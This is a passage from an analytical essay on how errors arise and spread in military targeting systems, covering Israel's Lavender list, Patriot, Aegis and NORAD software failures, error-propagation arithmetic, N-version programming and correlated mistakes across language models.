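where *c* is the share of all fighters who are on the list, and both probabilities refer to people with the same features. Suppose 20% of the people with a certain pattern of calls are on the list. If the list contains a quarter of all fighters, the formula says that 80% of people with that pattern are fighters. If it contains half, the answer is 40%. The order in which the software ranks people stays the same, but the meaning of a high score changes completely. The formula also assumes that listed fighters resemble unlisted ones, which is doubtful if the list consists mostly of senior men and the army is looking for junior ones. It is not known whether Lavender converts its scores this way, but any version of the method has to deal with the missing labels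 somehow.

The labels that did exist may have been wrong. A source who worked with the data science team told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made the software more likely to select other people with civilian patterns of communication. Other officers said the software sometimes flagged police, militants' relatives, people with the same name as an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

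B. said the system produced 37,000 potential human targets at its peak. The number changed with the threshold, and on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list included many civil defence staff and police officers.

The reported 10% error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff manually examined a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90% of the selections were correct. The army then approved general use of its lists. Because everyone in the sample had already been flagged, the 10% is the share of flags that were wrong, as in the last column of the table, and needs no correction for the base rate. At that rate, 37,000 flags would include 3,700 wrong ones. In a population of 2.3 million, that is a false-alarm rate of about 0.16%.

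The uncertainty in this figure comes more from the definition of a correct answer than from chance. If the staff checked 300 people, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 3.4 percentage points. Abraham writes that the check measured "affiliation with Hamas", but later says the remaining 10% were not members of its military wing. Hamas also ran a government, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without belonging to the military wing. If 15 of every 90 people confirmed as affiliated had such civilian jobs, only 75% of the people flagged would have been fighters. The check also covered only the threshold in use at the time, and flags at lower scores were probably wrong more often.

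Officers then spent little time on each name. B. said he checked dozens of targets a day, taking about 20 seconds each to confirm that the person was male, often from the voice. He said most of Lavender's mistakes involved a target who had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check would miss all of these mistakes because the person using the phone was also male.

B. still defended the approach, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer said checking junior militants was not worth the time, and accepted that some attacks would be mistakes. B.'s comparison is fair, since grief and anger also cause errors, but knowing whether he was right would require an error rate for officers choosing targets by hand under the same pressure.

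### The military's reply and later reporting

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this account and said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. Under IDF directives, analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition, and commanders must assess the expected civilian harm case by case. UPI (2024) reported that on 7 April 2024 spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information.

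The IDF's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture. The speaker said that his unit ranked people and set a threshold, though he also said that humans made the final decisions. The conflicting accounts of independent checks could both be accurate, since they may partly concern different things. The IDF describes what its rules require, and the officers describe what they did.

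Later work has added detail, but much of it rests on the same reporting. Woodcock and Rehak, a legal researcher and a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rehak lists phone locations, payments, video surveillance and family relations among the data Israel holds on Gaza, and says this information comes from journalistic investigations. In September 2026 Yuval Abraham, who wrote the original article, and Rachel Szor released the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), the film draws on accounts from 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel. The original article had only six witnesses, but the two groups may overlap, and Abraham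 worked on both investigations.

Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, says more generally that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems. The main unknowns are the training data, the definition behind the 90% figure and the threshold on any given day. It is also unclear how many of the 37,000 people the air force attacked, and how many of those attacked were fighters.

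Some critics think the error rate is secondary. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI mattered mainly because it allowed far more attacks. The army said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. Two of Abraham's sources said the army at one stage accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, although the IDF denies using such blanket allowances. If the sources are right, a perfectly accurate list could still have led to thousands of civilian deaths. Scale also affected error, because officers said the threshold was lowered to meet the demand for more targets. A lower threshold would have raised the share of people on the list who were not fighters.

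### Preference, statistical bias and social bias

People often describe errors like Lavender's as bias, but the word has several meanings. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) finds that researchers who work on training data use the word broadly, for structural flaws such as skewed proportions of categories and inconsistent labelling.

A harmless preference is an inclination that the designers want and can justify. SIPRI's example is a weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank. Statistical bias is consistent error in one direction. A model that overestimates every crowd by 20% is statistically biased, even if it treats all groups alike. Social bias unfairly disadvantages certain people, often because the system's data reflect existing inequalities. SIPRI's example is a decision-support system that recognises light-skinned civilians more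 often than dark-skinned ones.

A model can match its labels perfectly and still show social bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* describes how police in the United States make more arrests in poorer neighbourhoods, which skews crime data against Black citizens. A model that predicts arrests accurately will repeat that pattern if people use it to predict crime. Human Rights Watch raises a similar concern about Israel, which has banned Palestinian human rights groups in the West Bank as terrorist organisations. If developers used equally broad definitions of terrorism for Lavender's training data, the model could learn them.

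Recent research on military AI has mostly examined how bias could arise and what the law requires. An earlier SIPRI paper by Blanchard and Bruun traces bias to society, to data processing and algorithm development, and to use. Bias can arise in use when the population changes during a war or when a system adapts to a particular user's preferences. In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, a 2025 post on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog, Bruun and Bo write that the resulting harm is likely to be more complex and subtle than policy debates suggest. According to SIPRI's 2025 study, bias can lead to harm mainly when a system mistakes a protected person for a target or fails to detect the person. Some of the study's experts thought the danger grows as the assessment depends more on human behaviour. For example, recordings of surrender are rare, and the gestures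 people use vary from place to place.

SIPRI based its conclusions on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop about hypothetical cases. These sources give good reasons to expect bias, but they do not measure how common it is in systems that armies use. Experiments have found regional differences in the targets that language models choose, but they did not measure how often a recognition model mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

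### What more data can repair

Holland Michel argues in Just Security that AI cannot be "debiased". He thinks every computer system is biased against something or someone in some context, and the best an army can do is avoid the contexts where that bias matters. SIPRI also thinks bias cannot be removed entirely, but puts more emphasis on reducing it.

Developers can repair particular faults. If a detector misses red crescents because its training data contains too few of them, adding more photographs should help, and a new test can show whether it did. Better labels can help too. *Navigating the muddy waters* describes a method called LACBL, which compares the labels in a dataset with the distribution it infers from groups of similar items, then adjusts the labels. On several real datasets, it improved the labels and the accuracy of the resulting models.

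Some forms of equal treatment conflict with each other. For example, suppose two districts have 100,000 adults each, and fighters make up 5% of adults in the first and 0.5% in the second. In both, a model finds 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of other adults. In the first district, 950 of the 5,450 flags are wrong, or 17%. In the second, 995 of 1,445 are wrong, or 69%. A civilian faces the same risk of being wrongly flagged in either district, but a flagged person in the second is far more likely to be a civilian. To reduce the 69% to 17% while still finding 90% of the fighters, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate in the second district to about 0.1%, and civilians in the two districts would then face different risks. More data can reduce all these errors, but as long as the model makes mistakes and the base rates differ, it cannot be equal on every measure.

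More data reduces random error but does not correct a mistake that all the labels share. A percentage estimated from 100 random examples has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 10,000 examples reduce it to about 1 point. Suppose 40% of the people in a dataset are fighters, but the annotators also count civil defence workers as fighters and arrive at 50%. Ten thousand more examples labelled the same way will bring the estimate closer to 50%. To correct it, someone has to change the definition and relabel the examples, which requires evidence of what each person did.

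Lavender, as the officers described it, generally had enough data. The commander of Unit 8200 had written that "the more information, and the more variety, the better", and Israel surveilled Gaza extensively. More phone records might have helped the software work out who was using a phone, but no one could have determined from them whether a civil defence worker belonged on the list.

SIPRI recommends using recent, local examples that include minorities, dialects and family structures, because they should reduce both the number of people wrongly flagged and the number of civilians the system fails to recognize. Collecting these examples may require closer surveillance of the same population, which some of the experts SIPRI consulted regard as a necessary trade-off for a more representative dataset. A buyer may not know which local examples are missing, since private companies train many of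 the underlying models and may keep their data secret.

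## Errors that start in code and interfaces

A recognition model's output reaches users through ordinary software that keeps the time, numbers the tracks, formats the messages and draws the screen. Flaws in such software caused deaths long before armed forces used machine learning. The Patriot air defence system, the Aegis system on US warships and the US missile warning network of 1980 were rule-based, but they are still relevant because systems such as Maven depend on the same kinds of clocks, messages and displays. Investigators could also examine these older systems closely and sometimes found the exact fault, whereas outsiders cannot examine Lavender in this way.

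### A tenth of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

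When Patriot's radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The radar then processes only the signals from the range gate, an area around that point. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system filters out the real missile.

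The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the program had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends, just as 1/3 never ends in decimals. The computer held numbers in registers of only 24 bits and cut off the remaining digits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). Each tick of the clock therefore lost

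0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds.

In 100 hours the clock ticks 3,600,000 times, and the loss grows to

3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate from the target.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
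| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile flying at about 2,000 metres per second. At the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift after 100 hours would be closer to 575 metres. Either shift is far more than the system can tolerate, because it already loses its target after about 20 hours.

Skeel noticed that the accumulated timing error does not fully explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times come from the same inaccurate conversion, their errors almost cancel. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than 2 millimetres. He learned that programmers adapting the 20-year-old software to fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate conversion routine, but not in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed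 it. The computer was therefore subtracting a truncated time from an accurate one. This left the whole accumulated error in the result and made tracking less accurate than if the programmers had kept the old routine throughout.

The Army had two weeks to prevent the failure after its Patriot Project Office received Israeli data on 11 February. The data showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, and the system loses a target at 50%, so the limit was 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. According to GAO, officials did not calculate this limit and assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. Patriot's designers had expected batteries in Europe to move every few hours to avoid detection by Soviet forces, but in Saudi Arabia they mostly stayed in one place.

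Officials released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify a limit. By the time of the attack, the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting it would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

A working gate might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel mentions serious doubts that Patriot could hit Scuds at all. But the flaw left the crew with no track to fire at.

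### Patriots and friendly aircraft in 2003

Twelve years later, at the start of the Iraq War, Patriot batteries made the opposite error and shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait early on 23 March 2003, and both crew members died. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

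The error began with the rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Programmers had based the rules on the many types of missile available worldwide, so they were very broad, and the Tornado matched them when it began to descend. The next check was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft sends a coded reply to a radio signal. The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could not use a second, unencrypted form of IFF because it had not loaded the codes. The missing reply also counted towards the missile classification, so the crew could not treat the two as independent evidence.

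The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US investigators concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

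On 2 April a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to the official summary, as described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also marked it as a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake. Each unit's report made the others more confident that it was a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

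*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and studied the shootdowns for the Army. He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile where it was heading and homed in on the jet.

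Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives a third version, taken from a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which an operator approved the system's recommendation without checking it independently. The accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire. If Hawley is right, the safeguard added after the first shootdown failed because an order to prepare had the same effect as an order to shoot.

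The second battery's report may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed. Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could create "ghost tracks" of missiles that did not exist when they were close together and following the same aircraft. If that happened here, the two batteries made a common-cause error, and their agreement was poor evidence that either was right.

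Hawley traces part of the problem to reused software logic. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot faced a more crowded and ambiguous sky at lower altitudes. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and only nine ballistic missiles that Patriot had to engage. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, it estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft.

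This is the base-rate problem again. If there were two million sightings, two mistaken shootdowns would be one error per million sightings. But Hawley counted only 11 Patriot engagements, so the two against friendly aircraft were 18% of the total. The other nine were against real missiles, with eight successes and one probable success, so a test that used only missiles would have made the system look excellent.

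The Army later restricted Patriot to manual mode against aircraft, according to Brookings, but crews still typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The restriction alone would not have protected the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the software had classified both as missiles.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and helps to direct weapons, correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. The official investigation mainly blamed human error, including stress.

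Ding looks for the cause in the display. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not how quickly it was rising or falling. During combat, operators had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s, had argued for a rate-of-change indicator. His managers objected that the screen had little room, that more information could overload operators and that the radar might give unreliable rates. His supervisor also said the Navy had never asked for one.

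The track numbers may have added to the confusion. According to a later reconstruction, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131, the number another US ship had given it. The system then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. When the crew asked for an update on 4474, they would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft, which was descending. Alternatively, someone may have mistaken the decreasing distance to the airliner for its altitude.

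Neither explanation is certain, but under either one, every number on the screen could have been right. Nobody corrected the report before the decision to fire, which came only about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

The US missile warning network produced more frightening errors, but people caught them. On 9 November 1979, test data entered the live system at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that watches for attacks. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to phone President Carter when he learned that the warning was false. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* reports that NORAD took three minutes to recognise and correct the error. By coincidence, the last genuine block of messages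 was numbered 001 and the first test block 002, so the numbering showed no break.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false warnings of June 1980. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check its communication lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random.

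At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. The number soon jumped to 200. The duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force at any sign of attack, so crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. In the Pacific, a flying command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

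Staff at the command posts recognised the error within minutes because some satellites and radars sent data to them directly, and that data showed no missiles. The false numbers also followed no plausible pattern and differed from one command post to another. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to the president, adds that NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false numbers. This helped NORAD's staff judge that no attack was under way, but it also kept them from seeing what they were sending to everyone else.

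NORAD changed its software to catch the fault if it recurred, but the change failed to catch it on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer. It later gave the line-check messages a different format and added a screen showing what it was sending out. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

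Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because staff recognized that the data was false. That is fair, but the staff had independent sensor data, which the people who fired on the Tornado lacked. The senators also asked whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack that began amid stray data. The Defense Secretary similarly worried that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real one.

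False indications were common at the lowest level. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes, and another 147 about possible threats. Only four events led to the next level of conference, and none to the final level, which would have included the president.

### Three explanations

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents holds that some systems will have accidents however careful people are, because the systems are complex and tightly coupled. Their parts interact in ways nobody predicted, and one event leads to the next before people can step in. The theory fits the coincidence of 1979 and the ghost tracks of 2003, and Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents. It does not fit Dhahran, where officials understood the fault and had already written a correction, or the weakness of IFF, which the Defense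 Science Board says many training exercises had already exposed. The 1980 warnings suggest that designers can loosen the coupling, since the direct sensor lines gave staff a way to interrupt the sequence.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations argue that good practice can prevent most accidents even with dangerous technology. They point to aircraft carrier crews and nuclear submariners, who learn from small failures and let experienced people depart from routine. Hawley thinks Patriot units fell well short of this standard. After 1991 the Army reduced its crews' training and experience and taught them rote drills.

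Ding replies that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the software. That claim is too strong for the Tornado, because the inquiry found that a short delay would probably have been enough. Better practice could also have helped at Dhahran, where a message telling crews to restart the system every eight hours would have kept the gate on target without a code change.

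Ding's own theory is that the cause lay in procurement, years earlier. In the "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, contractors build the system, and operators try it near the end, when major changes cost too much. Jaffe told him that the Navy's review of the Aegis software requirements was one meeting of a few hours. Jaffe's memory of the 1970s is weak evidence by itself, but auditors who finished their interviews before the Vincennes shootdown also found that tests of Aegis were unrealistic, partly because crews could guess where the test threats would come from.

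The 1980 missile warnings provide a further check on the procurement explanation, because Ding did not use them as a case study. GAO had warned the Air Force of serious problems with NORAD's new computers, but the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first false warning. This partly supports the procurement explanation, but GAO (1985) attributed the false warnings to a bad chip and lax test procedures, and a better computer would not necessarily have kept test data out of the live system.

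Ding recommends developing software in short cycles, with operators involved from the start. His example is the planning software for the 2021 airlift from Kabul, whose developers used feedback from users to fix an outage within 12 hours. He acknowledges that this was a single mission and that mistakes would have had milder consequences than in his other cases. If the waterfall method was typical of US military software, it cannot by itself explain why some systems had fatal accidents and others did not.

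Dhahran also shows that quick software changes can be dangerous. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and by Skeel's account an incomplete modification turned a harmless rounding error into a dangerous one. Frequent updates help only if someone retests the whole program under the conditions in which crews use it. The Army did not run an endurance test on Patriot until after the war.

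Procurement best explains why known flaws stayed in these systems, while crew practice had more to do with whether a flaw led to a death. Normal accident theory is most convincing for the few events that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

### What carries over to AI software

Mistakes like those of 2003 still happen. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 that had been misidentified as an anti-ship missile, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

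ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on AI in warfare, argues that brittle and opaque systems are "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and proposes certifying systems before the military awards a contract. The older cases support early scrutiny, but a certificate is evidence of reliability only under the conditions it covers. Patriot could have passed a test for a few hours of use in Europe and still failed at Dhahran.

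Testing a recognition model by itself would miss some of the flaws described here. For example, suppose a model correctly labels a vehicle as a missile launcher. If the tracking software later gives that vehicle's number to a bus, the label moves to the bus.

Replacing one component can also cause errors, as it did in Patriot's clock. For example, a display might show only detections with a confidence score above 0.90. If developers install a better-calibrated model that gives 0.80 to many real launchers the old model scored at 0.95, those launchers will disappear from the screen unless someone also changes the threshold. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude inside Maven calls for checking every component that uses the language model's output for similar mismatches.

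NORAD reproduced its 1980 fault by running the same equipment in the same configuration. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so investigators need a record of the input, the model version, the settings and the output. The Patriot systems used in 1991 had no built-in recorder, and US commanders declined to attach external ones because they feared shutting the system down. The first measurements of the drift therefore came from Israel.

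There is little public evidence about AI-written code in military systems, but the older cases suggest where AI coding tools could help. Such a tool could search Patriot's program for every place that needed the new conversion routine, and could write a test that simulates 100 hours of running. It might not write that test if the specification says that batteries move every few hours. If the same model writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same wrong assumption into each, and the program will pass. The people who approve the code may also trust it too readily, as Patriot crews trusted their software. A separate team could reduce the risk of missed errors by basing its tests on records of how crews actually use the system, including how long they leave it switched on.

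## How an error passes from one stage to the next

A wrong label, a drifting clock and a reused track number can all introduce errors into the same targeting chain. Whether an error causes a failure depends on whether later stages pass it on, enlarge it or correct it.

### Five stages in a row

Suppose a chain has five stages: detection, fusion, nomination, strike options and approval. Each stage produces a right output 95% of the time when its input is right. If no stage ever corrects a wrong input, the final output is right only when all five stages get it right:

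0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

About 23% of final outputs are wrong, although a test of any one stage by itself would find an error rate of only 5%.

Now suppose that each stage repairs half of the wrong inputs it receives. Let *p* be the probability that a stage's input is right. Its output can be right in two ways. Either the input was right and the stage kept it right, which has probability 0.95*p*, or the input was wrong and the stage repaired it, which has probability 0.5(1 − *p*). Adding the two gives

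*p*(next) = 0.95*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*).

If the first input is right, *p* starts at 1 and the five stages give 0.950, 0.928, 0.917, 0.913 and 0.911, so the chain is right about 91% of the time.

| Stages completed | Stages repair nothing | Stages repair 10% of wrong inputs | Stages repair 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| 3 | 86% | 87% | 92% |
| 5 | 77% | 81% | 91% |
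| 10 | 60% | 73% | 91% |

With repair, the share of right outputs eventually levels off at *r*/(*r* + *e*), where *r* is the share of wrong inputs that a stage repairs and *e* is the share of right inputs that it spoils. Here *r* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.05, which gives 91%. If stages repair only 10% of wrong inputs, the result is 67%. Repair can also help more than better components. Raising every stage from 95% to 97% without repair brings the five-stage chain to only 86%.

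The formula treats every output as either right or wrong, but an estimated location may be off by 5 metres or by 500, and the smaller error may not affect the choice of aircraft. The formula also keeps each stage's rates the same in all conditions.

A more serious assumption is that errors at one stage are independent of errors at another. Suppose instead that every stage fails on the same 5% of scenes, those with snow. Even if no stage corrected another's errors, the chain would be right 95% of the time, not 77%, because all the errors would fall on the same scenes. But the stages could not correct one another in snow, so the 5% would stay wrong however many checks the army added.

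A stage also needs information to repair an error. A planning program that receives only the label "launcher" and a pair of coordinates cannot detect that the vehicle is a timber truck. The officer who approves the strike is also a stage, and how often she repairs errors depends on what she can see and how much time she has.

A targeting chain is partly a loop, because damage assessments become records for the next round. If each of five stages adds an error to 5% of cases and no errors are repaired, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of outputs are right after two rounds.

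### How an error gains credibility

Errors often spread because a later stage treats an uncertain output as a fact. Suppose a vision model gives an 80% probability that a vehicle is a military truck, an analyst is 70% sure that an intercepted call came from it, and voice software gives a 90% probability that the speaker was a certain commander. If the three judgements are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%. The summary passed to the next stage may still read "the commander is in the truck", with no probability given.

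Thresholds can also remove information that the next stage needs. A display that shows every detection scoring above 0.90 puts the same box around a detection scored 0.91 as around one scored 0.99. If the scores are well calibrated, 100 detections at 0.91 include about nine mistakes on average, and 100 at 0.99 include about one. A planner who receives all 200 boxes without their scores cannot tell which group to check first.

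A model's output can also be mistaken for new evidence later. Suppose fighters use 10% of the houses in a district, and a model flags those houses nine times as often as the others. One flag raises the odds that fighters use a house from 1:9 to 1:1, or 50%. If someone enters the flag in a database and an analyst later counts the entry as a second source, the odds are multiplied by nine again, to 9:1, or 90%, though nobody has observed anything new. An old record can also mislead, as appears to have happened at Minab, because a coordinate doesn't show when it was recorded.

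Sharing a component changes how failures are distributed. If 100 headquarters use separate models that each misread 1% of images independently, an image misleads one headquarters on average. If all 100 use the same model, the average is still one, but 1% of images mislead every headquarters and the rest mislead none. The headquarters would then confirm one another's mistake. Maven could spread an error this way wherever its users rely on the same model or record.

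### Inherited errors in automated vehicles

Tracing a wrong output to its source is difficult because a log may show that a stage was wrong without showing whether it inherited the error. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model for this problem in automated vehicles. It distinguishes primary errors, which a module makes by itself, from propagated errors, which result from faulty input from an earlier stage.

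In their model, each stage has a constant rate of primary errors, and every recent error upstream raises the rate for a while:

error rate at time *t* = λ₀ + the sum of *αβe*^(−*β*(*t* − *tⱼ*)) over earlier upstream errors.

Here λ₀ is the rate of primary errors, *tⱼ* is the time of an upstream error, *α* is the average number of later errors it causes, and *β* sets how quickly its effect fades. In one simulation, λ₀ was 0.5 per unit of time, *α* and *β* were both 0.3, and two upstream modules each made 0.2 errors per unit of time. The upstream errors therefore caused 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 later errors per unit of time, or about 19% of the later stage's total of 0.62.

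The model gives only a probability that any single error was propagated. If the later stage fails one unit of time after the only upstream error, that error contributes 0.3 × 0.3 × *e*^(−0.3), or 0.067, to a total failure rate of 0.567. The probability that the failure was propagated is therefore 0.067/0.567, or about 12%.

The researchers also divided the record into short windows to save computing time, and counted only links within each window. With 500 windows, the estimated rate of primary errors rose from 0.481 to 0.533, and the estimated *α* for one of the upstream modules fell from 0.295 to 0.251. An investigator with only short stretches of log would make the same mistake and blame the last stage for errors that began earlier.

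Pan and colleagues then ran a driving simulator in which camera-based and laser-based detectors supplied data to a stage that located objects on the road. They made the detectors fail at rates taken from earlier work on bad weather, such as 60% for both in fog. They fitted their model to the first 180 seconds of each run and used it to predict the number of errors in the last 20 seconds. The new model was clearly more accurate than standard models that ignore propagation when bad weather came and went. The standard models did about as well when the weather stayed the same, which makes sense because a steady error rate is easy to extrapolate whatever causes it. But all the data came from simulations, and the researchers knew in advance which stages fed which.

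### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers often try to stop errors by adding redundancy. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and do so independently, at least two fail on about the same three inputs in a million. But if all three also share a fault that one input in 10,000 triggers, the resulting common-cause errors make the vote fail on at least 100 inputs in a million, over 30 times as often.

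*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written versions of a simple anti-missile program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. It first had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each version. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which they had good reason to trust after several million earlier tests.

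Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of inputs. Yet on some inputs, as many as eight programs failed at once. If failures were independent and every program failed on 1% of inputs, which is more than any did, the chance of eight failing together anywhere in the million tests would be only about 1 in 5,000.

Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar. People working separately can still make mistakes at the same difficult points. The experiment could not have revealed a mistake in the specification itself, because all 28 programs followed it.

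Most of the students had worked in computing for only a few months, so professionals might have made fewer or different mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Their original paper says that engineers must allow for shared errors when they calculate the benefit of voting, but it does not say that voting is useless.

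It may be impossible to measure those shared errors in the most critical software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot show that failures are independent at the very low failure rates such software needs. Testers would need billions of trials to observe even a few joint failures at a rate of one in a billion.

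Cost used to discourage N-version programming, since five versions cost about five times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new interest in the method now that language models write programs cheaply. But if one language model writes all five versions, they no longer have separate authors, and even separate authors did not guarantee independent failures in 1986.

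### Language models that make the same mistakes

Different language models often agree on wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one question all 37 picked the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others 36 of them did. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of these cases, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between the models. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so replacing two mediocre models with two good ones may leave mainly the mistakes they share.

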